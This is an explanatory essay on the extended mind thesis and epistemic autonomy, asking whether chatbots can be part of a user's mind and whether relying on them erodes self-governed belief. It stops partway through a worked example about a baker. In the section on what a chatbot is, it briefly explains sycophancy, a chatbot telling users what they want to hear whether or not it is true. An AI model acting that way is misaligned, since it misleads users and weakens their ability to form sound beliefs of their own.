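# The extended mind and epistemic autonomy in thinking with AI chatbots

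## The extended mind thesis and distributed cognition

The extended mind thesis is the claim that resources outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking. On this view, a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs, much as the owner's brain holds others. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the standard statement of the thesis.

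The extended mind thesis has gained practical interest because many people now reason, remember and form opinions in long exchanges with AI chatbots. If a tool can be part of a mind, perhaps a chatbot can be. Either way, we can ask whether the beliefs people work out with a chatbot are still their own. This is a question about epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs and inquiries. Whether a chatbot can be part of a mind depends largely on how the original argument works and what it requires of a tool.

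### From Tetris to the parity principle

Before Clark and Chalmers, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had defended a form of externalism, arguing that what people mean depends partly on their surroundings. Two physically identical people could mean different things by "water" if the liquid in their worlds differed chemically. In such cases the surroundings affect meaning through each person's history, and the two people behave identically. Clark and Chalmers instead proposed an "active externalism", in which the outside resource drives the thinking while it happens, so a change in the resource can change what the person does.

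The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that their argument has two main parts, one about cognitive processing and one about particular beliefs. The part about processing starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose study Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 100 with the button, plus about 200 to select the button. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, so the button press helps them think as well as place the piece.

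Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Rotating shapes with the implant seems to be as much a cognitive process as ordinary mental rotation. But the button performs the same computation as the implant and differs only in being outside the skull. Excluding it for that reason would assume that the mind stops at the skull, which is the point in dispute.

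From this they draw a general rule, now known as the parity principle, that a process that would count as cognitive in the head should also count as cognitive outside it. Their original wording is a little more careful. They claim that if a part of the world functions, as we confront a task, as a process we would have "no hesitation in recognizing as part of the cognitive process" if it took place in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

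The parity principle does not require outside processes to work the way the brain does. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls it a "rule of thumb" and denies that he and Chalmers ever claimed a match in the details. Imagining the process inside the head keeps its location from affecting the judgement of whether it is cognitive. The principle does not define "cognitive", but Clark thinks people already understand roughly what cognitive processes do, well enough to apply that understanding to animals and imaginary Martians.

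### Otto and Inga

The better-known part of the argument is a reply to anyone who accepts all this but still holds that beliefs are in the brain. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to go. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes new information in it and looks up old information. He too hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

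The argument runs as follows:

1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. She was not thinking about it, but people are not thinking about most of what they believe.
2. What makes a piece of information a belief is the role it plays. It is available when the person needs it, it can come to consciousness, and together with the person's desires it guides action.
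3. The address in the notebook plays this role for Otto.
4. The remaining differences between Otto and Inga are too shallow to matter.
5. Therefore Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and the notebook entry partly constitutes that belief.

The argument depends heavily on its second premise, which is a form of functionalism, the family of views that define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. Clark readily accepts the functionalist label. In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham identifies the version Clark needs as common-sense functionalism and argues that it does not imply the extended mind thesis.

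Clark reports that the most common response is to reject the third premise by arguing that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so the extra step explains nothing in his case either.

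Clark and Chalmers consider several of the differences that the fourth premise dismisses. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon's tampering or too much alcohol could also disrupt Inga's memory. Otto's access to his notebook is slow, but their imaginary character Lucy still has beliefs even though the link between her memory and the rest of her mind is also slow. Otto has to look at a page, whereas Inga simply remembers. They reply that if Otto and his notebook form one cognitive system, the flow of information between them is internal to that system, and calling it perception assumes that they do not form one. This reply shows only that the objection begs the question. It gives no independent reason to count the pair as one system, so the argument for doing so still depends on the similarity between the notebook's role and that of Inga's memory.

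Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who some time ago wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there, even though he is physically the same as Otto from the skin inward.

Clark and Chalmers recommend this wider use of "belief", whether or not it matches ordinary usage, because they think it groups together things that deserve the same explanation. Their argument is therefore partly a proposal about how to classify, and it will appeal less to anyone who thinks, as several critics do, that brains and notebooks need different explanations. They also allow that conscious experience may depend on the brain alone.

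Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's mind can extend into other people. In an unusually interdependent couple, some of one partner's beliefs might be held in the other's mind, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. They also argue that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

### The trust-and-glue conditions

Plainly not every written fact within reach is a belief of the person who could read it. To explain what is special about Otto, Clark and Chalmers list four features of his case, which later writers call the trust-and-glue conditions:

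- Constant use: the notebook is "a constant in Otto's life", and he will rarely act without consulting it where its information would be relevant.
- Easy access: the information is "directly available without difficulty".
- Automatic endorsement: when Otto retrieves information from the notebook, he "automatically endorses it". He accepts it without checking, as people normally accept their own memories.
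- Past conscious endorsement: Otto consciously endorsed the information "at some point in the past", and it is in the notebook "as a consequence of this endorsement".

Clark and Chalmers are confident that constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement play a crucial role in whether information counts as a belief. They call the status of past conscious endorsement as a criterion "arguable", because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever consciously endorsing them. In a footnote, they add that this condition makes a belief depend partly on its history. They suggest that one could drop the historical element, or keep it as long as belief depends mainly on present features.

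Although it appears in a footnote, the choice matters because the condition ensures that Otto's notebook contains only what he has already accepted. Without it, a resource that its user relied on constantly and did not check could supply beliefs the user had never considered.

In *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, Heersmink (2014) describes the conditions as necessary for extension. But Clark and Chalmers (1998) say that the term "belief" gradually becomes less apt as these features are lost, and that in-between cases may have no definite answer. They thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them.

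In *Memento's Revenge* Clark gives only three conditions, leaving out past endorsement. He explains that automatic endorsement means the information "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny" and the person should trust it about as much as a clear memory. Otto's notebook meets the three conditions, but a book on a shelf at home does not. Mobile access to Google fails because people do not accept what it returns without scrutiny, or at least should not be assumed to. Other people also fail, with rare exceptions.

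Smart (2017), in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, notes that Otto's notebook contains his information, whereas a phone often only gives access to information stored elsewhere. Someone with a phone but no connection may therefore be unable to get the information. Smart concludes that the availability of the information is what matters, and doubts that a separate condition about the device is needed.

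### Tools that complement the brain

Otto's notebook stands in for a memory that no longer works well, so it is more natural to ask how closely it resembles memory than to ask this of most tools. In *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, John Sutton distinguishes two waves of thinking about the extended mind. The first rests on the parity principle, and the second on what he calls the complementarity principle, the idea that outside resources need not copy the format or workings of anything in the brain, and can contribute to thinking because they differ from it.

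Notebook entries are separate from one another and stay the same until someone changes them, while memories in the brain blend, interfere with one another, and change with later experience. Sutton thinks this difference helps explain why people write things down, though it would count against treating Otto's notebook as part of his mind if parity required close resemblance. In Heersmink's example, a designer finds it hard to see new forms in a mental image, but a drawing on paper holds more detail and can prompt ideas that the image did not.

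Richard Menary, another philosopher of this second wave, focuses on how people use tools and how that use changes them. Children first learn arithmetic by handling written symbols, and only later can they do some of the same operations in their heads. Menary argues that such training changes what the brain itself can do. The brain's abilities are therefore partly a product of external tools, and a comparison that treats the unaided brain as a fixed standard leaves this out.

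Complementarity cannot serve as a test of what belongs to the mind, whereas the parity principle at least has the form of one. A great many things complement the brain, and if all of them were parts of the mind, the mind would have no useful limits. Second-wave theorists have mostly responded by asking how closely a person and a resource fit together. Kim Sterelny proposed three dimensions of fit: trust, how far a person has adapted the resource to their own use, and whether one person or many use it. Heersmink expanded the list to eight.

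| Dimension | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information goes one way, returns to the person who stored it, or passes back and forth | A road sign only informs; a draft changes its writer's next thought |
| Reliability | How dependably the person can get at the information | A diary in the pocket, against a desktop computer at the office |
| Durability | How long and how often the person uses the resource | A shopping list used once, against Otto's notebook |
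| Trust | Whether the person takes the information to be true, with or without evaluating it | A diary entry, against a Wikipedia article by unknown authors |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to operate the resource | An experienced abacus user, against a beginner |
| Informational transparency | How easily the person understands the content | A photograph, against a brain scan |
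| Individualization | How far person and resource have adapted to each other | An annotated book, against a clean copy |
| Transformation | How far use changes the person's brain or skills, or the resource | A map user who comes to know the city without the map |

A relationship that scores high on all eight dimensions is clearly an extended system, and one that scores low on all of them is clearly a mind merely using its surroundings. There is a large area between the two, with no sharp boundary. Heersmink also declines to rank the dimensions, because a ranking would encourage people to overlook some of them. This framework describes ordinary tool use better than a yes-or-no test does. But if one tool scores high on trust and low on individualization, and another the reverse, it does not determine which is closer to being part of its user's mind.

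The dimension of information flow distinguishes storage from joint work. Otto writes an address down and later reads it back. Someone writing an essay puts down an outline, sees a gap, fills it and then revises the outline, so each step depends on the one before. Heersmink calls this reciprocal flow and judges that it binds person and tool much more tightly than storage and retrieval do.

### One calculation under four descriptions

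Four terms in this literature are easy to confuse, and one example helps distinguish them. Suppose someone multiplies 3,567 by 5,674 with pencil and paper. They work out four partial products, write them in columns and add them to get 20,239,158. Few people could do this without the paper.

Cognitive offloading means using the body or the environment to reduce the mental work that a task demands. A person who writes down 14,268 partway through a calculation no longer has to remember it while working out the next line. Using the term doesn't commit anyone to a view about where the mind ends.

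Scaffolding is outside support that helps a person think without being part of their mind. On this view, someone who multiplies on paper does the calculating in their head, and the paper makes this possible by keeping the figures in view. Embedded cognition is the view that thinking depends heavily on the environment but stays inside the organism. In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) uses "scaffolded" only for outside help with developing an ability, such as the worked examples from which a child learns long multiplication.

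According to the extended mind thesis, by contrast, writing and rearranging the figures can be part of the person's calculating. In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) say that the embedded and extended views agree that the surroundings matter but disagree about whether any of them are literally parts of the mind. Extended processes also differ from extended beliefs. The sheet of paper may be part of the process of multiplying for two minutes, but it doesn't store the person's beliefs as Otto's notebook stores his, because the person doesn't keep it or come back to it.

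Distributed cognition is the view that a cognitive process can be spread across people and artefacts, usually to a greater or lesser degree. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (2013), Edwin Hutchins, who did much to develop this view, goes further and treats it as a perspective on all cognition. He holds that any cognitive process can be seen as the result of interactions among parts. For example, a researcher can treat written multiplication as involving a hand, a column layout, a number system and some learned routines, and ask how the answer emerges from them. The same researcher could narrow the view to regions of one brain, or widen it to an accounts office where one clerk multiplies and another checks.

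Hutchins differs from Clark and Chalmers mainly in the place he gives the individual. An extended mind is someone's mind, with an organism at its centre, whereas a distributed system may have one centre, several or none. In Hutchins's example of a queue, the line of people records the order in which they arrived, even if nobody in it has memorised that order. A process can therefore be distributed across a person and a tool without the tool becoming part of that person's mind. When a human and a chatbot perform well together, that is evidence about the pair, and showing whether the chatbot is part of the user's mind requires a separate argument.

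The multiplication also shows how the division of labour can shift while the task stays the same. Heersmink observes that with pencil and paper, the person does most of the computing and the paper mainly helps working memory. With an abacus, the computation consists of the person moving the beads. With a pocket calculator, the person enters the numbers and the device does the rest.

### What a chatbot is

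A chatbot lies towards the calculator's end of that range, but it handles language and can take over work far less routine than arithmetic. It lets people converse with a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text.

A chatbot usually composes its reply only after the user asks, whereas Otto's address was already in his notebook before he looked for it. The model takes the conversation so far, calculates which fragments of words are likely to come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. It may look up web pages or documents along the way, but it still writes a new reply. The answer to a question can change from one day to the next, or when the user words the question differently.

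A chatbot may also store facts about its user. A conversation does not ordinarily change the underlying model, so without a memory feature, a chatbot starts each new conversation with no record of earlier ones. Many products therefore save notes, such as the user's occupation or current projects, or search past conversations, and add what they find to the model's input. These notes are the part of a chatbot that most resembles Otto's notebook, but the software, rather than the user, often selects and words them, and the user may never have read them.

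After a chatbot's underlying model has learned to predict text, developers typically ask people which of several replies they prefer and adjust the model to make replies of that kind more likely. This does much to make chatbots helpful and pleasant to use. But people can prefer a reply for reasons other than its truth, such as its agreement with their views, so the training can encourage sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to say what the user believes or wants to hear, whether or not it is true.

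Finally, a company can change a chatbot while people are relying on it, by replacing the model with a new version, rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, or altering what the program stores. The chat window may look the same afterward. Clark and Chalmers raised a small version of this problem in 1998, when they asked whether Otto would believe the newly installed information if someone had tampered with his notebook. They listed the question among their puzzle cases and did not answer it.

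## What epistemic autonomy is and whether it requires independence

Whether people lose any epistemic autonomy by working out their opinions with a chatbot depends on what epistemic autonomy is. Philosophers agree that it broadly means governing one's own beliefs and inquiries, but they agree on little else. Some have thought it requires relying on oneself alone. Most now deny this, and a few think the ideal of thinking for oneself does more harm than good.

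Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, distinguishes autonomy in choosing which questions to investigate from autonomy in deliberating about them. A student whose teacher sets the question can still weigh the evidence herself, and a reporter who picks his own topics may only repeat what his sources tell him. Governing one's beliefs does not mean choosing them at will. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Matheson rejects that assumption as a misconception, along with the idea that autonomy entails intellectual independence.

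### Four things that go by the name of autonomy

Discussions of autonomy often fail to distinguish four things: relying on oneself, governing oneself, having the skill to judge, and being free from manipulation. A person can have any one of them without the others. Suppose four investors all believe that a mining company is sound.

- Self-reliance: one investor takes nobody's word for anything and goes by her hunch about the company. She knows nothing about accounts and never asks whether her hunches are any good. A broker who profits from her mistakes has spent years feeding her distrust of experts.
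- Self-government: another thinks hard about whom to trust, chooses an adviser and reviews the choice every month. He cannot tell a good adviser from a bad one, and this adviser forges the results that he reviews.
- Skill: a trained accountant could find the fraud in the company's books within an hour. She never looks, because she believes whatever her brother says about money, and her brother is lying to her.
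- Freedom from manipulation: a retired teacher picked up the belief from neighbours who sincerely hold it. Nobody tried to mislead him, but he did no thinking of his own, could not judge the company if he tried, and never wondered whether his neighbours know anything about mining.

The case of self-government is the most open to dispute, because the man with the forged results governs himself badly. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski distinguishes the right to autonomy, which others violate by imposing their will on a person, from the successful exercise of that right. The man tries to govern himself, but the adviser prevents him from succeeding.

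Freedom from manipulation depends on how a person came by a belief. The review *Autonomous knowledge*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, recounts an example from the philosopher J. Adam Carter. Ann and Beth are psychological twins who both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe, but Ann read it in a book and scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it. Examining their present states of mind would not reveal the difference. Manipulation is distinct from ordinary pressure. The online essay *On epistemic autonomy* uses the term for how freely people can change their minds without social or financial pressure affecting them. Its example is a politician who sincerely changes her mind in mid-term and finds that her party colleagues start to dislike her. They have not deceived her, but their dislike makes it harder for her to be honest about her views.

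Accounts of epistemic autonomy list different elements. *Epistemic Autonomy and the Shaping of Our Epistemic Lives* (Kawall, 2024) draws on four that are common in theories of personal autonomy: self-governance, authenticity, self-creation and independence. *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) treats autonomy as a set of typical features that come in degrees, including figuring things out oneself and trusting others with good reason. On a graded view, someone who starts using an AI system could lose autonomy in one respect and gain it in another.

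### From self-reliance to self-direction

In 1784 Immanuel Kant described immaturity as the inability to use one's intelligence without another person's guidance. He blamed it on a lack of courage in people who do not lack intelligence, and made "Have the courage to use your own intelligence!" the motto of the Enlightenment. Ralph Waldo Emerson, in his essay *Self-Reliance* (1841), admired the person who keeps "the independence of solitude" in a crowd. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, considers Emerson more hostile to outside influence than Kant, because Emerson treats other people's opinions as a threat to individuality while Kant mainly celebrates self-determination. David Hume held that people can justifiably believe what others tell them only with support from their own senses and memory.

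Carter imagines someone who follows all three thinkers to the letter. She never trusts anyone uncritically, lets nobody guide her reasoning, and takes care that other people's opinions do not shape her. She is as independent as a person can be, but she cuts herself off from most of what there is to know. Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction* to a collection on epistemic autonomy quotes Elizabeth Fricker, who reaches a similar verdict. Fricker describes the supposed ideal as a person who "takes no one else's word for anything", and concludes that any being like us who tried to live that way would be paranoid, severely lacking in cognitive ability or deeply irrational.

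Zagzebski agrees that extreme self-reliance has no real value, and uses "intellectual autonomy" to mean "the right or ideal of self-direction in the acquisition or maintenance of beliefs". Its basic norm is conscientiousness, which means using one's faculties as well as one can to have true beliefs. A conscientious person reflects on what she believes and why. If she concludes that her doctor is more likely than she is to be right about a rash, conscientiousness requires her to believe the doctor, and she exercises her autonomy by deferring. Thomas Scanlon set a similar condition in 1972, allowing an autonomous person to rely on someone else's judgement provided she is prepared to give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct.

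People accept directions, dates and news from others all day without consciously reflecting on them, and it would be odd to say they give up a little autonomy each time. The reflective account is more plausible if it requires only that people be ready to reflect when something seems wrong.

In their 2007 book *Intellectual Virtues*, Robert Roberts and Jay Wood pay more attention to how people use guidance. They call an outside source of information, authority, criticism or sanction a "hetero-regulator", and hold that a person can make one her own, so that she governs herself in following it. Their example is a Catholic who understands her tradition so deeply that she thinks in its terms and can improvise on them. Carter builds on their account, holding that an autonomous person should outsource intellectual work up to the point where outsourcing more would make her lose the capacity to direct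 herself.

Levy (2023), in *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, objects that hardly anyone understands a tradition that well. Believers who know that their God is omniscient still tend to reason as though he had to finish one task before starting another, and people with some college science often think about living things in ways that contradict what they learned. Someone who does understand a tradition that well no longer needs the outside source, so the account doesn't help with the ordinary case of relying on experts in fields one does not understand. Roberts and Wood also suggest a weaker condition, under which a person need only see why the source has authority and submit to it willingly. Levy finds this more plausible, but thinks such a person is better described as thinking with the source than independently of it.

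Relational theorists hold that a person can be autonomous only if she stands in certain relations to other people. Several philosophers apply this idea to thinking as well as to action, including Benjamin Elzinga in *A relational account of intellectual autonomy* (2019). In *Intellectual Autonomy and Its Vices*, Tanesini explains why these relations might matter so much. She argues that the key to intellectual autonomy is answerability, the standing of someone who can answer for her own beliefs, and that a person enjoys its value only if others recognise that she has it. If they treat her as a mere source of information, like a footprint, they deprive her of that value, and in time she may lose trust in herself. Two people with the same abilities can therefore differ in autonomy because of how others treat them.

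### Levy's case for intellectual interdependence

Levy takes the need for so many qualifications as a sign that the virtue has the wrong name. He imagines a planet much like Earth whose philosophers count "shouting down", defined roughly as refusing to listen to others, among the intellectual virtues. When a visitor objects, they explain that the virtue lies in refusing to listen at the right time and to the right degree, and that it often calls for respectful listening. Although they would agree with us about every particular case, Levy thinks the name would harm them, because they would notice chances to close down a debate more readily than occasions to hear someone out. He considers "intellectual autonomy" almost as bad a name for a virtue that people show mainly by thinking with others and deferring to them.

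Levy's evidence of harm is the slogan "do your own research", a favourite of conspiracy theorists on social media. Educated critics usually mock them as hypocrites who have done no real research. As far as Levy knows, critics never reply that the demand rests on a mistaken idea of autonomy, so he infers that they share the ideal behind it. This observation about online arguments does not establish how much the philosophers' vocabulary influences them.

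Levy would replace autonomy with intellectual interdependence, a term he takes from Heather Battaly. Battaly defines intellectual autonomy as a disposition to think for oneself and interdependence as a disposition to think with others and consult them, and she argues that a good thinker needs both. She describes a person who becomes convinced that there is, or is not, sophisticated life elsewhere in the universe, although nobody can yet know. According to Battaly, this person thinks for herself too much but does not defer too little, since nobody reliable has an answer. Levy replies that the person does defer too little, because she should have learned from experts that the question is open. A layperson could not find that out unaided, and even an astronomer would need help from people in other fields.

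Levy holds that deferring well takes judgement. Someone who thinks with others looks for signs of competence and consensus, considers the speaker's values, notices when a claim is implausible, and contributes what she knows. Battaly suggests that a person surrounded by deceivers might do better to think alone. Levy answers that a loner in that position would avoid some falsehoods but gain no truths, and would in practice need other people's help even to discover the deception.

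Levy takes more seriously the worry that a group may need some stubborn members. People who see themselves as thinking together may withhold private information that conflicts with the group's conclusion, or drop a good objection too soon. He replies that dissent helps when institutions channel it, as anonymous peer review does, and that frank, respectful criticism is a way of thinking with others. But if standing out against a group counts as "interdependence", Levy uses that term about as loosely as his opponents use "autonomous" when they apply it to sensible deference.

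The two sides recommend much the same conduct and disagree mainly over which mistake people most need to be warned about. Levy's name for the virtue is a better warning for someone who trusts only their own research, while the older name may be better for someone who passes every question to a chatbot.

### The puzzle of deference

If deference is so often right, it is hard to say why anyone should think through a question that an expert could answer. Matheson states the puzzle for a novice who can identify the experts and find out what they think. If the experts agree, believing them is the most reliable way to get the truth. If they are divided, the novice should suspend judgement, since a novice is unlikely to settle a question that the experts could not. In both cases, the novice's own thinking seems to waste time or introduce error.

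One of Matheson's examples is a hockey fan who hears on the radio that Wayne Gretzky had so many assists that he would still lead the league in career points without any of his 894 goals. The fan could check this by adding up the figures from every game, but he would probably miscount. Similarly, an amateur baker who wants a complicated dessert to turn out well should leave it to Martha Stewart if she is there and happy to make it. John Hardwig had already drawn the general conclusion in 1985, when he wrote that where expert opinion is available, "one ought not to make up one's own mind" without first becoming an expert.

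Matheson answers that thinking can bring benefits other than the right answer. One of De Morgan's rules lets Dana, a logic student, replace "not both A and B" with "either not A or not B". She knows from her professor that the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. One night she works through it and sees why. She now has understanding as well as knowledge, and her professor could not give her that understanding just by telling her that the rule holds.

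Someone who has looked at the reasons for a belief is also better able to handle new evidence. For example, Bill might believe on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine, and then learn that certain studies were seriously flawed. He cannot tell whether to change his mind unless he knows whether his informant relied on those studies.

An inquiry can be worth the effort even if it doesn't answer the question. Suppose Pam, a philosophy student, spends a summer reading about what makes someone the same person over time. Experts disagree so widely that she cannot justifiably settle on an answer, but she learns the main arguments and objections. She may also happen to solve some other problem, and discovering what she cannot work out may make her humbler.

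These benefits are reasons only against mere deference, in which a person takes someone's word and inquires no further. People can believe the experts and then study their reasons, or think first and check with the experts afterwards. Matheson holds that if their conclusion conflicts with expert opinion, they are not justified in believing it. He adds that insisting on seeing the evidence can wrong a speaker. A man who demands proof before believing that his partner has fed the dogs shows a distrust she has not earned. A worker may do a credible colleague a serious injustice if he gives his own pleasant dealings with her harasser as much weight as her report of sexual harassment.

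Matheson therefore gives people a reason to study an expert's reasoning, but no reason to set their own verdict against the expert's. His view also allows others to supply the reasons and teach people how to assess them. By this standard, a user who asks a chatbot for an argument and works through it may gain understanding that a user who asks only for the conclusion does not, provided the argument is good.

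Matheson and Lougheed describe several other answers. Finnur Dellsén rejects solutions that appeal to benefits for the thinker, and argues that people owe it to others to think for themselves when doing so makes a consensus more reliable. Agreement among researchers is more reliable when each has examined the evidence than when they have copied one another. This explains well why experts should think independently, but gives a layperson whom nobody will consult little reason to do so. Jesús Vega-Encabo argues that autonomy is valuable for building and preserving one's identity as a thinker, which could give a layperson a reason too.

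Another answer, from Joseph Shieber, is to limit Kant's advice to philosophical, moral and mathematical questions. Few people object to taking an archaeologist's word for the age of a pot, but many feel something is wrong with adopting a moral view merely because someone else holds it. Sarah McGrath explains this feeling by arguing that to do the right thing properly, a person must act for the reasons that make it right. Someone who acts unreflectively on another's word does not do this. On her account, people can know moral truths from testimony and still fall short as moral agents.

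### Cognitive enhancement and self-direction

Carter (2017) examines how drugs and devices affect autonomy. Donepezil slows the mental decline of people with Alzheimer's disease. Modafinil treats narcolepsy, but healthy people also take it to improve their concentration. Both drugs change how a person thinks, yet modafinil seems the greater threat to self-direction. Carter rejects the explanation that donepezil treats a disease whereas modafinil enhances a healthy mind, because it leaves unclear why exceeding the normal level should matter to autonomy.

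He considers three cases in which enhancement seems to disconnect people from the way they form their beliefs. In a thought experiment by Michael Lynch, people have for generations looked up information by thought alone through brain implants, and they are lost when the network fails. In a second case, based on the work of Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, a visitor to a new town chooses an activity from the options in a search app and then follows its automatic suggestions. She thinks her own preferences led her to the result, though designers chose the menus. In the third, a healthy person takes a drug that improves her mood and increases her curiosity. People tend to regard what they judge good in themselves as part of their true selves, so she may mistake the drug's influence on her inquiries for her own.

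Carter argues that all three people lack cognitive integration, the two-way connection between a resource and a person's other abilities that lets each correct the other. He gives three conditions for it:

1. The resource is available to the person much as her own faculties are.
2. She accepts what it delivers by default, without normally scrutinising it.
3. She takes ownership of it, which means that she appreciates on respectable grounds that it is reliable.

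The first two conditions are close to Clark and Chalmers's conditions of easy access and automatic endorsement. Carter takes the ownership condition from Duncan Pritchard, and his argument relies mainly on it. The people with implants cannot meet it by asking their implants whether implants are reliable, just as a reader cannot establish that a law is valid from a statement in its own text. The visitor with the search app fails it because she does not know how far the menus have shaped her inquiry, and so she claims too much of it as her own.

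Carter then changes the cases but keeps the enhancements. The people with implants maintain other ways of finding things out and use them to check the implants. The visitor learns how menus steer her choices and corrects for it, as medical decision-makers in one 2008 study learned to do with similar effects. The person on the drug learns how it affects her view of herself. In Carter's judgement, none of them now has an obvious problem with self-direction, though they depend on the technology or the drug as much as before.

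Medical treatment can fail the same test. Xanax relieves anxiety but can cause memory loss, which patients may deny. A healthy person who takes modafinil, by contrast, can come to own its effects if she keeps track of how well she thinks on it. Carter concludes that even some extreme enhancements may be part of a person's autonomy.

The second condition discourages checking the resource, while the third requires grounds to trust it, so the two are in some tension. They are compatible if a person trusts the resource in ordinary use and keeps enough skill to notice when it fails. Heavy dependence would then require some independent ability, but Carter does not settle how much. In a footnote he suggests that ownership may sometimes require only appreciating that a resource is reliable and having a rough idea of what it is reliable at. By that standard, a person could own a tool even if she would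 never detect its failures.

According to *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (Carter, 2020), the spread of cognitive offloading onto devices also creates radically new ways to manipulate thought. If part of a person's thinking takes place in a device, someone could interfere with that thinking by altering the device, without touching the brain.

### Autonomy through dependence

Carter and Levy defend dependence in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, an open-access book that MIT Press published in October 2026. Levy had proposed in 2023 to drop the label "intellectual autonomy", but the book keeps "epistemic autonomy" and revises the concept. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'How We Govern Our Minds Through Others'*, its thesis is that epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools and technology. This goes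 further than saying that autonomy is compatible with dependence. Carter and Levy reject the ideal of self-sufficient knowledge, which they associate with Descartes, and argue that dependence is beneficial as well as inevitable. People manage their beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and the influence of others, so governing oneself is already a social activity.

The claim that autonomy requires dependence could mean only that nobody learns to think without teachers and a language, which even Kant could accept. Carter and Levy's research project considered a larger claim. *Epistemic Autonomy*, the Uehiro Oxford Institute's description of the project, proposes to explore how far people need scaffolding, including information, cognitive tools and other people, both to develop autonomy and to exercise it. None of this scaffolding has to be part of anyone's mind, so this defence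 of dependence does not rely on the extended mind thesis.

The researchers use the Covid lockdowns to illustrate the problem. Health authorities cited experts, and so did their critics, who said the official advice ignored mental health and the economy. A layperson who tried to settle the science alone was unlikely to do better than the experts, but still had to decide whom to believe. The researchers also find deference about facts, such as accepting an expert's word that vaccines are safe, much less troubling than deference about values, such as accepting an expert's word that the community's welfare should come before the individual's.

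The book covers artificial intelligence, hijacked attention, nudging, first-hand insight and feedback loops in what people believe. Carter and Levy's arguments have consequences for people who design digital platforms or work on AI law and mental privacy. The project's online course uses ChatGPT as an example of how people can outsource some of their thinking to technology.

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) applies the scaffolded view to large language models in medicine. Medical ethics has traditionally emphasised patients' independence in making decisions. The paper instead draws on a model in which autonomous decisions depend on epistemic and social supports, and it examines how language models could support informed consent.

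If Carter and Levy are right that valuable autonomy requires some dependence, then depending on a chatbot is not objectionable in itself. But their thesis does not determine which kinds of dependence are good. They set out to investigate when scaffolding stops supporting people's agency and becomes paternalistic, steering them for their own good. Carter's ownership condition suggests one way to tell helpful dependence from harmful. A patient who asks a language model about the risks of an operation can check its answer against what her surgeon says and what she has read elsewhere. If she can judge the surgeon and the reading only by asking the model, she is in the same position as the people with implants.

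## Can a chatbot be part of a user's mind?

A chatbot can do several kinds of work for its user, and the case for counting it as part of the user's mind is stronger for some of them than for others. Suppose that Nadia, who runs a small bakery, uses one chatbot in three ways:

- Recalling her own notes: she asks which mill she chose for rye flour, and the chatbot answers from a note that the software saved after an earlier conversation.
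- Answering a factual question: she asks how long an opened carton of liquid egg keeps in the fridge, which she has never known.
- Reasoning through an open problem: she spends an evening working out with it whether to open a second shop.

Clark and Chalmers drew their trust-and-glue conditions from an example about a notebook, so the conditions apply most directly to Nadia's notes. Her evening of reasoning is a better candidate for an extended process than for an extended belief. Gertler considers the claim that beliefs can be extended more contentious than the claim that processes can, and illustrates the claim about processes with someone who always keeps a calculator clipped to her.

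### Three uses under four conditions

| Condition | Her stored notes | A factual answer | An open problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Met if she rarely acts on such matters without them | Rarely met, since she asks most such questions once | Met at most by her habit of asking |
| Easy access | Met if the software finds the right note | Mostly met, though the answer may vary | No finished answer exists yet |
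| Automatic endorsement | Likely | Depends on the user and the subject | At odds with thinking the problem through |
| Past conscious endorsement | Met for notes she wrote or approved | Not met | Not met |

Constant use concerns particular information as well as the device. Clark and Chalmers say that a Filofax counts less clearly as part of its owner's belief system if she often answers relevant questions with "I don't know" instead of looking. They also contrast Otto with someone who consults a guidebook once. Nadia may never order flour without checking her notes, but she asks about the egg only once. Even if she asks the chatbot about everything, that doesn't mean she constantly uses any particular answer.

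Nadia always has her phone in her pocket, but she may not always be able to retrieve the note she needs. An occasional outage matters no more than Otto's being unable to read his notebook in the shower, but the software also chooses which notes to pass to the model, and it may miss the one about the mill if she words her question differently. Clark and Chalmers said they would hesitate to credit their character Lucy with a belief if she had to struggle to retrieve it and only sometimes succeeded. A memory feature that works only when Nadia words her question well is close to that case.

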